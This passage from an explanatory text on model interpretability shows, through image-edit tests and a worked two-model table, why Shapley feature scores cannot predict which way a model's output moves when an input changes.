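We can also compare several kinds of edit. The image researchers repeated their tests with different edits, such as rotating the pieces of a picture instead of shuffling them, and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the results come from a side effect of one edit. However, rotating and shuffling both create visible edges, so the two tests could share the same problem.

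Sometimes the unfamiliar inputs are the ones we care about, as with the two sensors that agreed throughout training but could later disagree.

### Why a score can't predict every change

If a feature's marginal Shapley value is not zero, the model depends on that feature somewhere on the product domain. The converse fails even for linear models, because the Shapley value β_i(x_i − μ_i) is zero whenever the feature equals its mean, however large its weight β_i is.

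A non-zero score can also leave out what we most want to know. Suppose a feature X takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability, and two models use only this feature:

| Value of X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Output of model B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

At X = 3, both models output 6, which is 2 above average. Shapley values have to add up to this difference, and the marginal version gives unused features a score of 0, so X gets a score of 2 in both models. But raising X to 4 increases model A's output and decreases model B's, so the score alone doesn't show which way the output will move.

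A better algorithm for computing the score wouldn't distinguish the two models, because any method must give X the same score in both if its scores add up to the difference from the average and unused features score zero. Averaging the absolute values of the scores over all five inputs doesn't distinguish them either, because the result is 2.4 for both.

Together, the scores at all five inputs distinguish the models, since they show how the output changes with X. But to find out what happens when X rises from 3 to 4, it is easier to run each model at 4, where model A outputs 8 and model B outputs 2. With many features we can't test every combination, so we have to decide first which changes we care about.
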